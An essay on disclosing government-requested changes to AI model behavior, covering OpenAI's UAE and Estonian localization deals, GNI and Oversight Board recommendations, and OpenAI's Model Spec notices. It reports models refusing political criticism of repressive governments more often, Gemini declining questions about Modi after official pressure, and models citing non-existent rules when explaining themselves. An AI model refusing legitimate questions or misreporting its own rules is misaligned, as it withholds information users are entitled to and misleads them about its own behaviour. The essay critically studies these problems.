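# Public disclosure of government-requested changes to AI model behavior

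## How governments get a say in what a model answers

Companies that develop large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, shape what those models answer, refuse, omit, add or emphasize. Governments increasingly want a say in this. A government request, in the broad sense relevant to disclosure, is any order, contract term, formal demand or informal approach by which a state asks a developer to change what a model does. Often only the state and the developer know about the request, and people disagree about whether that should continue. Some want developers to publish every request along with the reply. Others would accept published rules and a notice to users whenever a restriction applies. There is also a case for keeping the terms confidential, perhaps with an overseer who reads them.

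In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, to build a version of ChatGPT tuned to the language, political outlook and speech restrictions of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser, so an agreement with the company is hard to distinguish from an agreement with the state.

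The sourcing of that story is uneven. OpenAI officials confirmed only that the fine-tuned version was for use by the country's government. The description of the tuning came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The most contentious detail, that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, came from a single person who had worked on the project. That reported hope does not show that the UAE demanded such a line, that OpenAI agreed to it, or that any engineer had acted on it. The parties were still working out the details, and Albergotti wrote only that the version might have some restrictions.

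Ordinary users in the UAE were to keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to withhold what Emirati law prohibits and to tell users when it did so. For example, if a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law. This is an in-response notice, a message inside an answer that tells the user that the service has withheld or added something and why. In the UAE, the clearest promise of such a notice applied to the global product, rather than to the separate version that had prompted the talk of a political line.

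Abu Dhabi and OpenAI have since signed more deals. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), one project will translate a defined set of government rules into machine-readable form so that systems running on OpenAI's models can help officials assess permits and certificates. Its first pilot concerns food imports. A separate five-year agreement with Inception42, an Abu Dhabi supplier of applied AI, is meant to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, enterprise and education. The National does not mention the tuned ChatGPT. Two days later, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reported remarks by Rod Solaimani, OpenAI's policy lead for the region, who described the cooperation as covering energy, government enablement, investment and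 AI deployment. Neither article covers how a model for ministries would answer questions about Emirati politics, and the two do not establish whether the February version exists, or in what form.

### Estonia's tutor

Estonia asked OpenAI to help tailor an app for its schools. AI Leap, a national programme under the education ministry, gives upper secondary students the app, which uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for education. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the ministry, university researchers and OpenAI tailored the app. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the pilot as incorporating local curricula and teaching approaches.

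The Estonian app behaves considerably differently from ordinary ChatGPT. When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app asks what the essay is for and whether time is short, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study partly written with AI assistance, reports that the programme continuously tests the app against 19 behavioral criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes, and adjusts it where it falls short. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its answers brief. It must also recognize warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind the programme, told GovInsider that advice to call 911 doesn't help a teenager in Estonia, because the emergency number there is 112.

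Few people would object to any of this, and the Estonians discuss it openly. But a government that can have a model tested against 19 criteria for good tutoring could also have it tested on how it talks about the royal family, and engineers would do both jobs in much the same way. Both count as "localization", which means adapting a model to a country's language, law, culture or political preferences. A press release can announce a localized model without specifying which of these the government cared about.

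A model has leanings even if no government has asked for changes to it. AI Leap's overview of a risk analysis it commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists "value drift" as one of twelve risks, meaning that an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state. Estonia is worried about what an American company's defaults might teach its students. An Emirati official could describe the UAE's interest in nearly identical words. This is a reason to be careful with the idea that a government request spoils an otherwise neutral product. It is also why the content of a request matters much more than the fact that a government made it.

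Requests like these are likely to multiply because developers now invite them. In a sovereign AI deal, a developer supplies a government with AI infrastructure or a model adapted to that country. OpenAI launched a programme for such deals, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025, with a first target of ten projects (OpenAI, 2025). It offered data centers and a version of ChatGPT for citizens, adapted to their language and culture, all "in coordination with the US government", which gives a second state some part in the arrangement. Few countries can build a frontier model themselves, so most that want one with local characteristics have to ask a developer for it. Greece and Slovakia have also partnered with OpenAI on adapted classroom chatbots, according to tportal's *Dok se drugi bave zabranama i ograničenjima AI-ja*. OpenAI published its own account of localization on 6 February 2026, the same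 day as Albergotti's report. In it, OpenAI names Estonia and says it is exploring pilots with "other countries", but does not name the UAE.

### Four places to change an answer

What outsiders can learn about a government request depends heavily on which part of the system the developer changes to carry it out. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model continues text in a useful way. Ordinary software passes the user's words to the model and returns its reply. A developer can intervene at four layers of this system.

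A developer can leave documents out of the training data, the text from which the model first learns, or add others or make some count for more. China requires that training datasets embed "core socialist values", according to the *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics that works on free expression and privacy. Changes to training data are the hardest to see. The staff who chose the data know what they excluded, and a regulator may know if it inspects, but users can't distinguish a deliberate omission from an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. Such changes are also expensive for a foreign developer. Albergotti reports that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive. A small state that buys an adapted version of a global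 model will therefore probably get its changes at a later stage.

Fine-tuning is further training after the main run, on a much smaller set of examples or graded answers. If the examples decline to discuss a subject, or discuss it in a certain tone, the model learns to do the same, even on questions that no example covered. OpenAI uses techniques of this kind to adapt ChatGPT, for instance to a local dialect. The people who wrote or graded the examples can see what behavior they were aiming for, and so can a government partner that supplied or reviewed them. But the resulting change is spread across the model's weights and cannot be read as a list of forbidden subjects, so even the developer has to test the model to find out what it does. Outsiders can run a behavioral test, which infers how a model treats a subject from its answers to a fixed set of prompts. They can seldom compare the model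 with its earlier version, though, unless the developer has released the weights of both.

System instructions are plain text that the operator of a service places before each conversation, such as an instruction to reply in Estonian or to ask a question before giving an answer. The operator may be the developer or a customer who builds on the model. GovInsider reports that in Estonia, an in-house team at AI Leap refines these instructions in response to user feedback. Anyone who has the text can easily read it, and an operator could quickly publish it in full. By default, though, users do not see it, and a customer who writes instructions may not know what the developer has placed ahead of them.

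Filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user does, and block or replace what they catch. The Global Network Initiative notes that China and Russia require output filters that apply their own definitions of illegal content, including political alignment. The operator can see the filter's rules and, if it keeps logs, each time the filter acted. A user may see that an answer was blocked, but if the service substitutes a bland reply without explanation, the user has no good way to tell whether a filter replaced the answer or fine-tuning made the model evasive.

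A developer may use several of these layers to carry out a single request. If a government asks that a model not insult the head of state, the developer could write a few hundred fine-tuning examples, add a line to the system instructions, and set up a filter to catch what those miss. Different people at the company might know about each change.

### Five ways for a government to ask

How a request arrives also matters, because it determines what documents exist. The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five types. Its brief also covers chips, energy and export controls, which have little to do with what a model answers, so the table below includes only the examples that affect model behavior. The last column is an inference from the nature of each type.

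| Type | What it consists of | A change in behavior | What there is to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court rulings | Models in China learn from data that must embed "core socialist values" | A law that is usually public; orders to single companies, which may be secret |
| Soft governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | A developer that follows Australia's AI Ethics Principles might tune its model to treat groups more evenly | A published text, with little on specific answers |
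| Investment | Public money, or private money that a state steers | Latin American countries back Latam-GPT, a model designed around the region's languages and culture | Funding agreements |
| Procurement and usage | The state's buying power, and its conditions for its own use of AI | A US order of July 2025 limits federal contracts to systems free of "top-down ideological bias", so a vendor may adjust its model's political answers | Tender rules, usually public; the contract, often partly secret |
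| Diffuse and informal intervention | Indirect policies, and direct pressure without a legal order | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias; a company that gave way would change how its model speaks of politicians | Perhaps a letter, perhaps only a phone call |

Real arrangements can fit more than one row. Estonia is an investor in AI Leap, since it is paying half the cost, and also a customer that sets conditions. The UAE project looks like procurement because the version was for government use, but there was also an investment link. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, had bought OpenAI shares a few months earlier, and Albergotti thought Emirati capital might be crucial again as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought a further $50 billion. A government whose money a company needs may be able to influence a model without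 putting its requests in a contract.

A confidentiality clause in a contract can forbid one or both parties to reveal the passage that describes how the model should behave. A party may still disclose the parts of the agreement that reflect well on it. The Estonian education minister has spoken publicly about her country's deal, and tportal reports that it keeps student data under Estonian control and bars OpenAI from training its wider models on them.

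Informal pressure is government influence without a legal order, such as a call, a warning or a hint about contracts. The Global Network Initiative uses the older American term "jawboning" for officials threatening regulation, or the loss of some benefit, to push a company into changing its models. Under the same heading it includes measures that most people would welcome, such as the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which included watermarking, and the British agreement to test models before release. Informal requests are therefore not necessarily made in bad faith, but they are hard to check. International human rights law allows a state to restrict expression only under a law that the public can read and that is precise enough to follow, and the initiative observes that informal interventions meet this condition less easily than formal ones. A developer's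 disclosure adds fairly little to what a diligent reader could already find out about a statute, but it might be the only record of a phone call that outsiders ever see.

### What, to whom, when and for which products

Disclosing government requests can mean publishing the request, the developer's reply, or the resulting change in the model. In the UAE case, these would be what G42 or the government asked for, what OpenAI accepted or turned down, and how the finished version differs from the ordinary ChatGPT.

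Government requests and changes to a model's behavior do not always match. If a developer refuses a request, nothing changes, and a policy of publishing only changes would keep the attempt secret. A developer might also soften its model's answers after watching an attorney general threaten a competitor, without receiving a request itself. And if a company agrees to something as vague as respecting local sensitivities, its own engineers decide what that means. The resulting change can go well beyond what the government had in mind, and someone who read only the agreement would not know.

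The audience for a disclosure could be the person reading an answer, customers who build products on the model, the public, or an overseer such as a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. An overseer is useful only if it is independent of whoever made the request. The Global Network Initiative notes that developers in China file security self-assessments with the Cyberspace Administration before they deploy a model. However, that agency is part of the state that imposes the restrictions.

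The timing of disclosure depends partly on its audience. A notice in the model's response reaches the user with the answer. Internet companies have mostly disclosed government requests later, in periodic transparency reports that cover the requests they received and how they responded. A typical entry counts takedown requests, which are demands to remove or block specific online content. A developer could also publish before launching a localized model, while objections might still change it, or wait until a contract or an investigation has ended.

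Finally, a commitment may not cover every product. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, applies both to first-party products, which OpenAI itself offers to the public, such as ChatGPT, and to products that customers build or run on its models. But OpenAI makes its promise of in-response notices for first-party products. On its face, that promise would not cover a chatbot for Emirati ministries, and it might not cover whatever UAE organizations build on the Frontier platform over the next five years. Civil servants who use such a system, and residents whose cases depend on its answers, may have no way of knowing that another version of the same model would have answered differently.

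## The case for publishing every request and the reply

The fullest statement of this position comes from the Oversight Board, a group of 20 experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta does not control. Some of the Board's earlier cases concerned government pressure on Meta to remove posts, and in July 2026 it turned to language models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that ten commercial models refused requests to criticize repressive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticize freer ones. The Board could not determine the cause. Training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions could each produce such a gap, and people outside the companies have no good way to tell whether a government asked for any of them.

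The Board therefore wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output. These disclosures would cover training, fine-tuning and any review before release, and would be repeated after release. Companies should also publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law. When a restriction blocks or shapes an answer, the user should get a notice that names the country and the restriction. This applies whether the restriction comes from a law, an explicit company policy, a formal request or informal pressure. Developers should look for restrictions that their models have learned by accident, and tell business and government customers how they manage such risks.

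The list of stages matters because a request can arrive long before a model is released. China, for instance, licenses models before deployment as an additional check on compliance with its censorship rules, according to the Global Network Initiative. If a regulator obtains a change during such a review, the public never sees the earlier answer, whereas when Meta removes a post, at least its author knows what is missing.

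The Board's request, read literally, is for the company's response and an explanation of it, which a company could paraphrase. Publishing the official's letter itself would go somewhat further. The request also covers only what a model produces. Police ask AI companies for users' conversations too, but that is a separate problem, mostly about privacy. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a US case in which the government tried to identify a ChatGPT user from their prompts.

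The Board states its position twice, and the version near the end of its report is weaker. There, the Board says companies "should now decide how" to disclose their responses, and it limits the notices to users to legal restrictions. This may be loose drafting, but a developer could satisfy the weaker version with a notice system that leaves out informal requests, such as phone calls from ministers.

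Neither version is binding. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* points out that the Board has no power to bind AI companies in general, and that even Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* reports that several AI companies did not immediately reply when asked about the study.

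The Board has made similar requests of Meta, with some success. It asked Meta to formalize how it receives and answers government requests for removals, and to count requests that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's own rules. The separate count is useful because an official who reports a post as a breach of Meta's rules doesn't need a law to support the request. An official could do the same with a chatbot by reporting that an answer breaches the developer's policy on harassment. The Board also asked Meta to tell users when a removal followed a government request. Meta did this in 2024 and published evidence that the notices reached people.

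### What "where feasible" gives away

The Global Network Initiative makes a similar request but allows more exceptions. Its October 2025 brief recommends that companies disclose government interventions "where feasible" and notify affected users where local law permits. Its one-page summary for companies, the *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, uses "where possible" instead of "where feasible".

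In the brief's more practical annex, the Global Network Initiative asks companies to make sure both they and the government document each intervention, to keep records, and to decide in advance what to do when officials won't put a demand in writing. It assigns the duties toward users to deployers, the companies that put a model into service. A deployer should tell users which laws and policies are behind government interventions and how it responds to them.

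| What companies should do | Oversight Board, opening summary | Oversight Board, closing section | Global Network Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to governments | Disclose and explain them at every stage of a model's life | "Decide how" to disclose and explain them | Disclose interventions "where feasible" |
| Policy on government demands | Publish it | Publish it | Adopt one, and publish it "where possible" |
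| Notices to users | For laws, company policy, formal requests and informal pressure | For legal restrictions | Case by case, where legally possible |
| Internal records | No request | No request | Document and keep a record of interventions |

A lawyer can check whether the exception for local law applies, but the recommendation includes no test of feasibility, so each company would apply its own. Some obstacles are real, such as a court order forbidding disclosure or a change to the model that is too mixed up with others to describe separately. But a company can also create an obstacle by signing a confidentiality clause covering how a national model should behave, and then truthfully say that disclosure is no longer feasible. Since sovereign AI deals are contracts, the feasibility exception could cover most of what a reader would want to know about them.

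The legal exception has a different weakness. It is widest where speech is least free, because a state that makes it a crime to insult the king can also make it a crime to tell users about the restriction.

Companies would still keep records when either exception applies. Companies that join the initiative accept independent assessment, and the annex would bring AI services into those assessments where relevant. An assessor or a judge could still see a file that a company can't publish this year, and the public could see it once the contract has ended. The recommendation would be much stronger if it also asked a company that withholds a request to say so and give the ground. This would take little effort in most cases, and readers could then see how often each company used the exception.

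The working group's membership probably explains some of the brief's hedging. The Global Network Initiative says that Google and Meta contributed to the brief alongside civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and The Future of Free Speech. The Initiative does not list OpenAI or Anthropic as members of the group, so nobody should read the brief as a promise by either company.

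The Board is the clearest supporter of publishing every request and the reply. Other free-expression groups offer less specific support. The Future of Free Speech (2025) has published a study of how public and private governance of generative AI affects expression. The Global Network Initiative also names two human rights organizations, Article 19 and Access Now, as advocates of rights-based AI governance. But a group can support rights-based governance and still think that publishing the rules is enough.

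### People can contest only what they know about

Someone who asks a chatbot for a short history of a protest movement and gets a smooth summary has nothing to compare it with. The Board worries that users may suspect a government's influence but be unable to confirm it or rule it out. Asking the model doesn't help, because models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable. The Board found models citing rules that, as far as it could tell, did not exist. A trustworthy explanation therefore has to come from the company.

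The benefit of publishing the request itself is less clear, because some governments make their demands in the open. Persuasion's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* describes a February 2024 case in which a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini cited experts who had called his policies fascist. An Indian minister declared that the answer violated Indian law, and Google apologized. Until at least December of that year, Gemini answered questions about Modi and fascism by saying it couldn't help right now.

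The minister's public statement showed what the Indian government wanted, but not what Google then changed, whether the change also affected answers about other politicians, or whether users outside India got the same refusal. In cases like this, the company's reply is the valuable part of the disclosure, while both the request and the reply matter when a government applies pressure privately.

Knowing about a restriction is also not enough to contest it. In a country that jails people for insulting the monarch, a published list of requests may give local users very little they can safely act on. The reply is that many of the people affected live elsewhere. The Board stresses that a restriction in a foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath many different products, can carry over into all of them. Its example is a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants a flyer about events in China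 or Saudi Arabia. That person can safely complain to the developer, switch to another model or write to a member of parliament, but only if they know about the restriction.

### What human rights law adds

Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict expression only under a public and precise law. It also sets two further conditions, which the Global Network Initiative explains using the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation. The restriction must serve an aim from a fixed list, such as protecting reputations, national security or public health. It must also be necessary, which means the state has to show "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat" and use the least intrusive means that would work.

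People who want every request published tend to rely on the requirement that restrictions be based on a public law, but this only supports publishing the rules. The state already meets the requirement when an official's letter cites a published statute. The necessity condition comes closer to supporting publication of every request, because it applies to particular restrictions and someone has to be able to check the state's reasoning in each case, but a judge could do that with a sealed file.

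The legal argument is strongest for informal pressure, where there is no rule for anyone to look up. It is also strong when the law itself violates the covenant. The Oversight Board notes that the Human Rights Committee considers laws that penalize criticism of the government incompatible with the covenant, so a developer that follows such a law has more to explain than one that blocks fraud.

How far the covenant applies here is somewhat uncertain. The committee wrote its interpretation with websites, blogs and search engines in mind, though it included any other electronic system for disseminating information. That description fits a public chatbot fairly well, but it poorly fits an assistant that drafts memos inside a ministry.

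The covenant also binds states, not companies. But the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out a responsibility for all companies, including developers, to respect human rights. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting requirements should look for ways to honor internationally recognized rights anyway. Under Principle 19, it should address harm that it is directly linked to through its business relationships. The Board infers that a developer should help the customers who build on its model understand when and why government pressure influences responses. That goes well beyond OpenAI's promise of in-response notices, which applies to its first-party products.

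The Global Network Initiative adds that companies should be able to demonstrate their efforts to meet these responsibilities. A developer could demonstrate its efforts to independent assessors by showing them its file of requests, without publishing anything. The case for publication therefore depends on the further view that the people who use the model are entitled to judge the restriction for themselves.

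International bodies have moved partway toward this position. Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, reports that in October 2025 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts issued a joint declaration affirming that freedom of expression must be part of the whole AI lifecycle, from design and training to deployment. The Board wants disclosure to cover roughly the same span. More than 90 countries and international organizations endorsed a weaker declaration at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. It called for "industry-led voluntary measures" and, by Anzabi's account, attached no accountability mechanism or rights standard to its talk of social good.

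### Who sets a model's values

Another argument for disclosure applies even when no one's speech is restricted. If millions of people get their explanations of history, law and politics from one model, whoever decides how it handles those subjects has a kind of power over those people, and they should know who that is. This applies to requests to add or emphasize something as well as requests to refuse. Parents would reasonably want to know if a ministry had asked for a classroom chatbot to present the national founding story warmly, even though such a request wouldn't censor anybody.

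This argument applies to the developer as well as the government. The Board notes in passing that if companies have clear preferences for or against particular governments, users and the public should know about them. Estonia, as a customer, raises the same concern when it worries about "value drift" from an American company's defaults. If a company published only government requests, readers would see what Abu Dhabi had asked for but not what the developer's own staff had decided beforehand. Companies should publish both, and documents such as the Model Spec already disclose some of the developer's decisions.

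The argument has a gap, though. A government could say openly that its education ministry had supervised the national model but refuse to give details, so people would know who had set the values but not what they were. The case for publishing the requests themselves also depends on the claim that people can't hold a ministry responsible for choices they can't see. This seems right for citizens of a democracy, who can vote the minister out, but only if they know what the minister did. The case is at least as good for people who never had a vote, such as foreign residents or users abroad whose product runs on the same model.

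### Harmless, refused and in-house

Neither the Board nor the initiative limits disclosure to objectionable requests, so their position appears to cover even Estonia asking that its school app refer students to Estonian support services. If harmless requests were exempt, the company or the government would have to decide which ones qualified, and both have an interest in defining "harmless" broadly. Harmless requests are also easy to disclose, because nobody minds. A developer could list dozens of them in a few lines, and a reader could see that a country had asked for a local curriculum and nothing about politics.

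Detail is a bigger problem than volume. A government might ask a developer to make a model refuse certain questions about explosives, and publishing the exact filter terms would help people get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) proposed in *Las empresas de IA generativa deben publicar informes de transparencia*, a Spanish summary of their English essay, that AI companies report how they define and detect each category of harmful content, how often it appears, and how well their countermeasures work. A company could report security requests at that level, naming the agency and the subject but leaving out the prompts. This is a concession, because the public would not see every word of every request, but the case for publishing them still seems to hold.

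Some critics object to the burden of disclosure in general. Perault argues in *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that many transparency mandates do little for users and are hardest on startups, which lack the legal staff to make sure that every statement is accurate. His firm has an obvious interest in the matter, and his targets are laws that would compel disclosure of things like training data and safety tests. The Board proposes no such law, and a startup that has never heard from a government would have nothing to list. The objection is stronger for a small company that gets many vague complaints from officials and has to decide which of them count as requests.

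The purpose of the Board's recommendation clearly favors including refused requests, though its wording is ambiguous because it asks companies to explain their responses to requests "affecting model output", and a request that the developer refused didn't affect any. Without the refusals, a reader can't distinguish a developer that resists most demands from one that receives few, and a government could keep asking one company after another in private until one agreed. The main drawback is that announcing a refusal might endanger the developer's staff in the country concerned. The Global Network Initiative tells companies to preserve the safety and liberty of their personnel as they manage these risks, and delaying publication until those employees have left would often be justified.

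This position applies least well to models that only a government uses. The Board would have developers inform their government customers through standardized documentation, but here the customer made the request. The arguments about expression mostly don't apply when a ministry decides how its own drafting tool should phrase things, since governments have long had style guides. They still apply when officials use the model to assess a permit or a benefit claim, because instructions that somebody else wrote then affect the applicant.

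For such uses, the Global Network Initiative recommends that governments, rather than developers, provide a public inventory of AI uses across their agencies. The inventory would show that a ministry has a model, but not necessarily what the ministry asked the developer to change, and it might leave out security agencies. Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* summarizes a UN working group's finding that rules on public purchases of AI tend to exempt defense and intelligence, where the potential for harm is among the greatest. A rule that developers should publish every request would conflict with those exemptions, and the Board does not say in its recommendations which should take precedence.

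### Embarrassment without change

One objection is that publication would only embarrass a developer's government partners and make the two sides trust each other less. The government would still want the same changes, and the developer would still need permission to operate. The Modi episode is decent evidence for this, since the dispute was public from the start and Gemini was still declining to answer ten months later.

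But the minister in that case made the demand publicly and evidently wasn't embarrassed by it. Disclosure should matter more for demands that a government would rather not defend. An official who expects the public to read a request may narrow it, cite an actual law, or decide not to send it. This effect is hard to verify because requests that were never made don't appear in any report. The closest thing to a test is the record of takedown reporting at internet companies. Disclosure is also useful when it doesn't change the government's behavior. A teacher who knows that a chatbot avoids a subject at a ministry's request can send students to a library, and a company can choose a different model.

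Estonia's ministry has talked freely about its requests, which suggests that how embarrassing disclosure would be depends a good deal on what a government asks for. But embarrassment is an imperfect guide to whether a request is justified. A request to play down rumors during ethnic violence might be sensible and still look terrible in a headline, so the developer would need to explain it well.

The more serious version of the objection is that governments would turn to other methods. Some would move from letters to phone calls, so the Board's inclusion of informal pressure is very important, and dropping it from the closing version of the notices would be a significant loss. Others might block the service, as Russia, Turkey and China already do with some AI services, according to the Global Network Initiative. Losing even a restricted chatbot may leave residents worse off. A government could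 also give the contract to a developer that does not disclose its requests. The first developer would have kept to its principles, but the public would know even less about the replacement model. A common rule for all developers would remove much of the second developer's advantage, but the Board has no power to impose one.

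## The case for publishing the rules and notifying users instead

OpenAI's approach places fewer demands on governments than the Oversight Board's. The company publishes the rules its models are meant to follow and promises to tell users when a local law changes an answer, but does not promise to publish government requests. A ministry that would switch developers to keep its requests private might still accept a notice that cites its country's public law.

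OpenAI set out this approach most fully in its localization post of 6 February 2026. Some of the commitments apply to every deployment, including the versions it builds with governments under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for manipulation, for exclusion at scale, or to undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation, and it commits to protecting people's privacy.

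OpenAI promises more for the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. These should give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localization may affect the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI omits something because of a legal requirement, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything it has added to a response.

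These commitments come from the Model Spec, but OpenAI's post leaves out a qualification. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) says that localization should never override the Spec's binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The promise of balance therefore protects users from changes that a government merely prefers, but not necessarily from those its laws require. This legal exception also explains how OpenAI can promise both to keep the balance of facts unchanged and to notify users when facts are missing, even though leaving out an important fact usually changes the balance.

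OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the new text with the previous one and writes that the revision leaves these high-level commitments unchanged. The revision does put more emphasis on obeying applicable laws in its account of the top-level rules, which neither users nor customers can override.

### Why a notice might beat a report

A notice reaches people when they can use it. Someone who asks about a banned political party and learns that the answer is incomplete can immediately look elsewhere. A transparency report might cover the same restriction six months later, and most people who asked would never read it.

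Notices can also cover restrictions that no official requested. If a developer's lawyers read a new statute and decide to comply before anyone contacts them, the company has no government request to publish, but a notice would still tell users that the model's answers have changed.

This approach also keeps the government's correspondence with the developer private. Officials can send a rough first draft of what they want, and the developer can turn most of it down without embarrassing them or putting its local staff at risk. Users don't need to see that correspondence to know that the developer removed something from an answer to comply with a law.

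The other half of the approach is a public standard that people can test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing the rules lets users work out whether an odd answer is a mistake or something OpenAI intended. For example, under the Spec's section on controversial topics, a model asked for the story of Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention that China censors discussion of them. The Spec's two examples of wrong answers are a refusal to discuss the subject and a pleasant account of the square's history and cultural significance that omits the massacre. Anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question and compare its answer with these examples, whereas a published list of government letters wouldn't show readers what a good answer looks like.

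OpenAI has made this kind of testing somewhat easier. Alongside its March 2026 explanation of the Spec, it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with few examples. The Spec also has a public change log on GitHub (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). If a government persuaded OpenAI to weaken a general rule, readers could see the edit but might not learn the reason for it.

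If a user tests ChatGPT and finds it evasive about a particular monarch, though, the test shows that it departed from the rules but not why. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for behavior up to three months ahead, so a model may not have caught up yet. Training can also teach a model something OpenAI didn't intend, and no training process covers every situation. A supporter of this approach can reply that the cause matters less than the fix, because the user can point to the rule and ask OpenAI to correct the answer. This reply is fairly convincing if the evasion is a mistake, but much less so if OpenAI has privately agreed to it.

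The Spec also leaves some things out. OpenAI says the public version may lack some details but is fully consistent with the behavior it intends, which is at least a promise not to follow different rules in secret. It also says the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter that blocks questions about a royal family might therefore never appear in the Spec. Users of consumer ChatGPT would have to rely on the promised notice to find out about it.

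### Which products the promises cover

The commitments on balance and notices may not apply where governments have the most influence. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, customers who build on its models and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles. It says the principles may not make sense in every case, and that people who want transparency can always use the consumer products.

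This probably puts the Estonian school app outside the strongest commitments. The app uses ChatGPT Edu, which institutions provide to their students, so it looks more like an organizational subscription than a consumer product. Estonia has been open about what it asked for, so the gap may do little harm there. Still, it's odd that OpenAI seems to encourage transparency but not require it for the one pilot it named in its localization post.

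Only the commitments that cover every deployment clearly apply to the UAE version, which OpenAI said was for government use. Whether they would prevent it from following the monarchy's political line depends on what counts as manipulation, which OpenAI does not define in the post. A drafting tool that phrases memos the way a ministry likes probably isn't manipulative, but a public chatbot that told residents their government had no serious critics probably would be. Many requests would fall between these, and OpenAI could decide on them without telling anyone.

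The Spec gives customers considerable freedom to choose the model's point of view, because its rule on objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the instruction. A ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models could similarly tell it to defend the ministry's policies, within the limits of OpenAI's separate rules on deception.

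The October 2026 revision kept this arrangement. Infobae reports that users and customers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what a person wants to hear. thezvi quotes a new example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give the arguments of both supporters and critics instead of quietly slanting its answer to suit the user. Likewise, ChatGPT shouldn't become more flattering about a king because the user lives in his country. But this protects users only from slants based on the model's guesses. In a government's own product, the government can explicitly ask for a perspective, and users may never see that instruction.

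OpenAI's fallback is that people can turn to the consumer version. This works reasonably well for a UAE resident who can open the global ChatGPT, but less well for a civil servant whose ministry approves only one AI tool. It does nothing for someone whose permit application an official assessed with a model's help, because the applicant never had a conversation with the model.

The consumer commitments also have a small gap. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and the lowest rank is a "guideline", which context alone can override. Localization may not override anything above that rank. But in the October 2025 version, the rule that no topic is off limits, which includes the Tiananmen example, is a guideline. Read literally, the commitment would let a localized ChatGPT avoid discussing Tiananmen. Other rules probably prevent this, since OpenAI says that consumer ChatGPT must not let third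 parties introduce omissions that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. Giving the rule that no topic is off limits a higher rank would remove the doubt.

### One question, three altered answers

Suppose a country passes a law against false news, and its courts jail six journalists under it. A user there asks ChatGPT what effect the law has had. ChatGPT would ordinarily say that the government wanted to stop dangerous rumors, report the six convictions, and explain why press groups want the law repealed. The table shows three ways to alter that answer and the notice that OpenAI's commitments appear to require.

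| Type of change | What the user reads | What the notice would say |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The answer leaves out the convictions, because a second law bans reporting on security trials | "This answer omits information about court cases because local law restricts reporting on them." |
| Addition | The answer includes a ministry's claim that the six journalists worked for a foreign power | "This answer includes added information," with a mark beside the claim |
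| Emphasis | The answer spends four paragraphs on the government's aims and half a sentence on the convictions | Nothing |

The notice works best for the omission, because the user then knows to search for court cases and has a good idea of why they are missing. A vaguer description, such as "some legal information", would help much less. OpenAI has not said how specific its notices will be.

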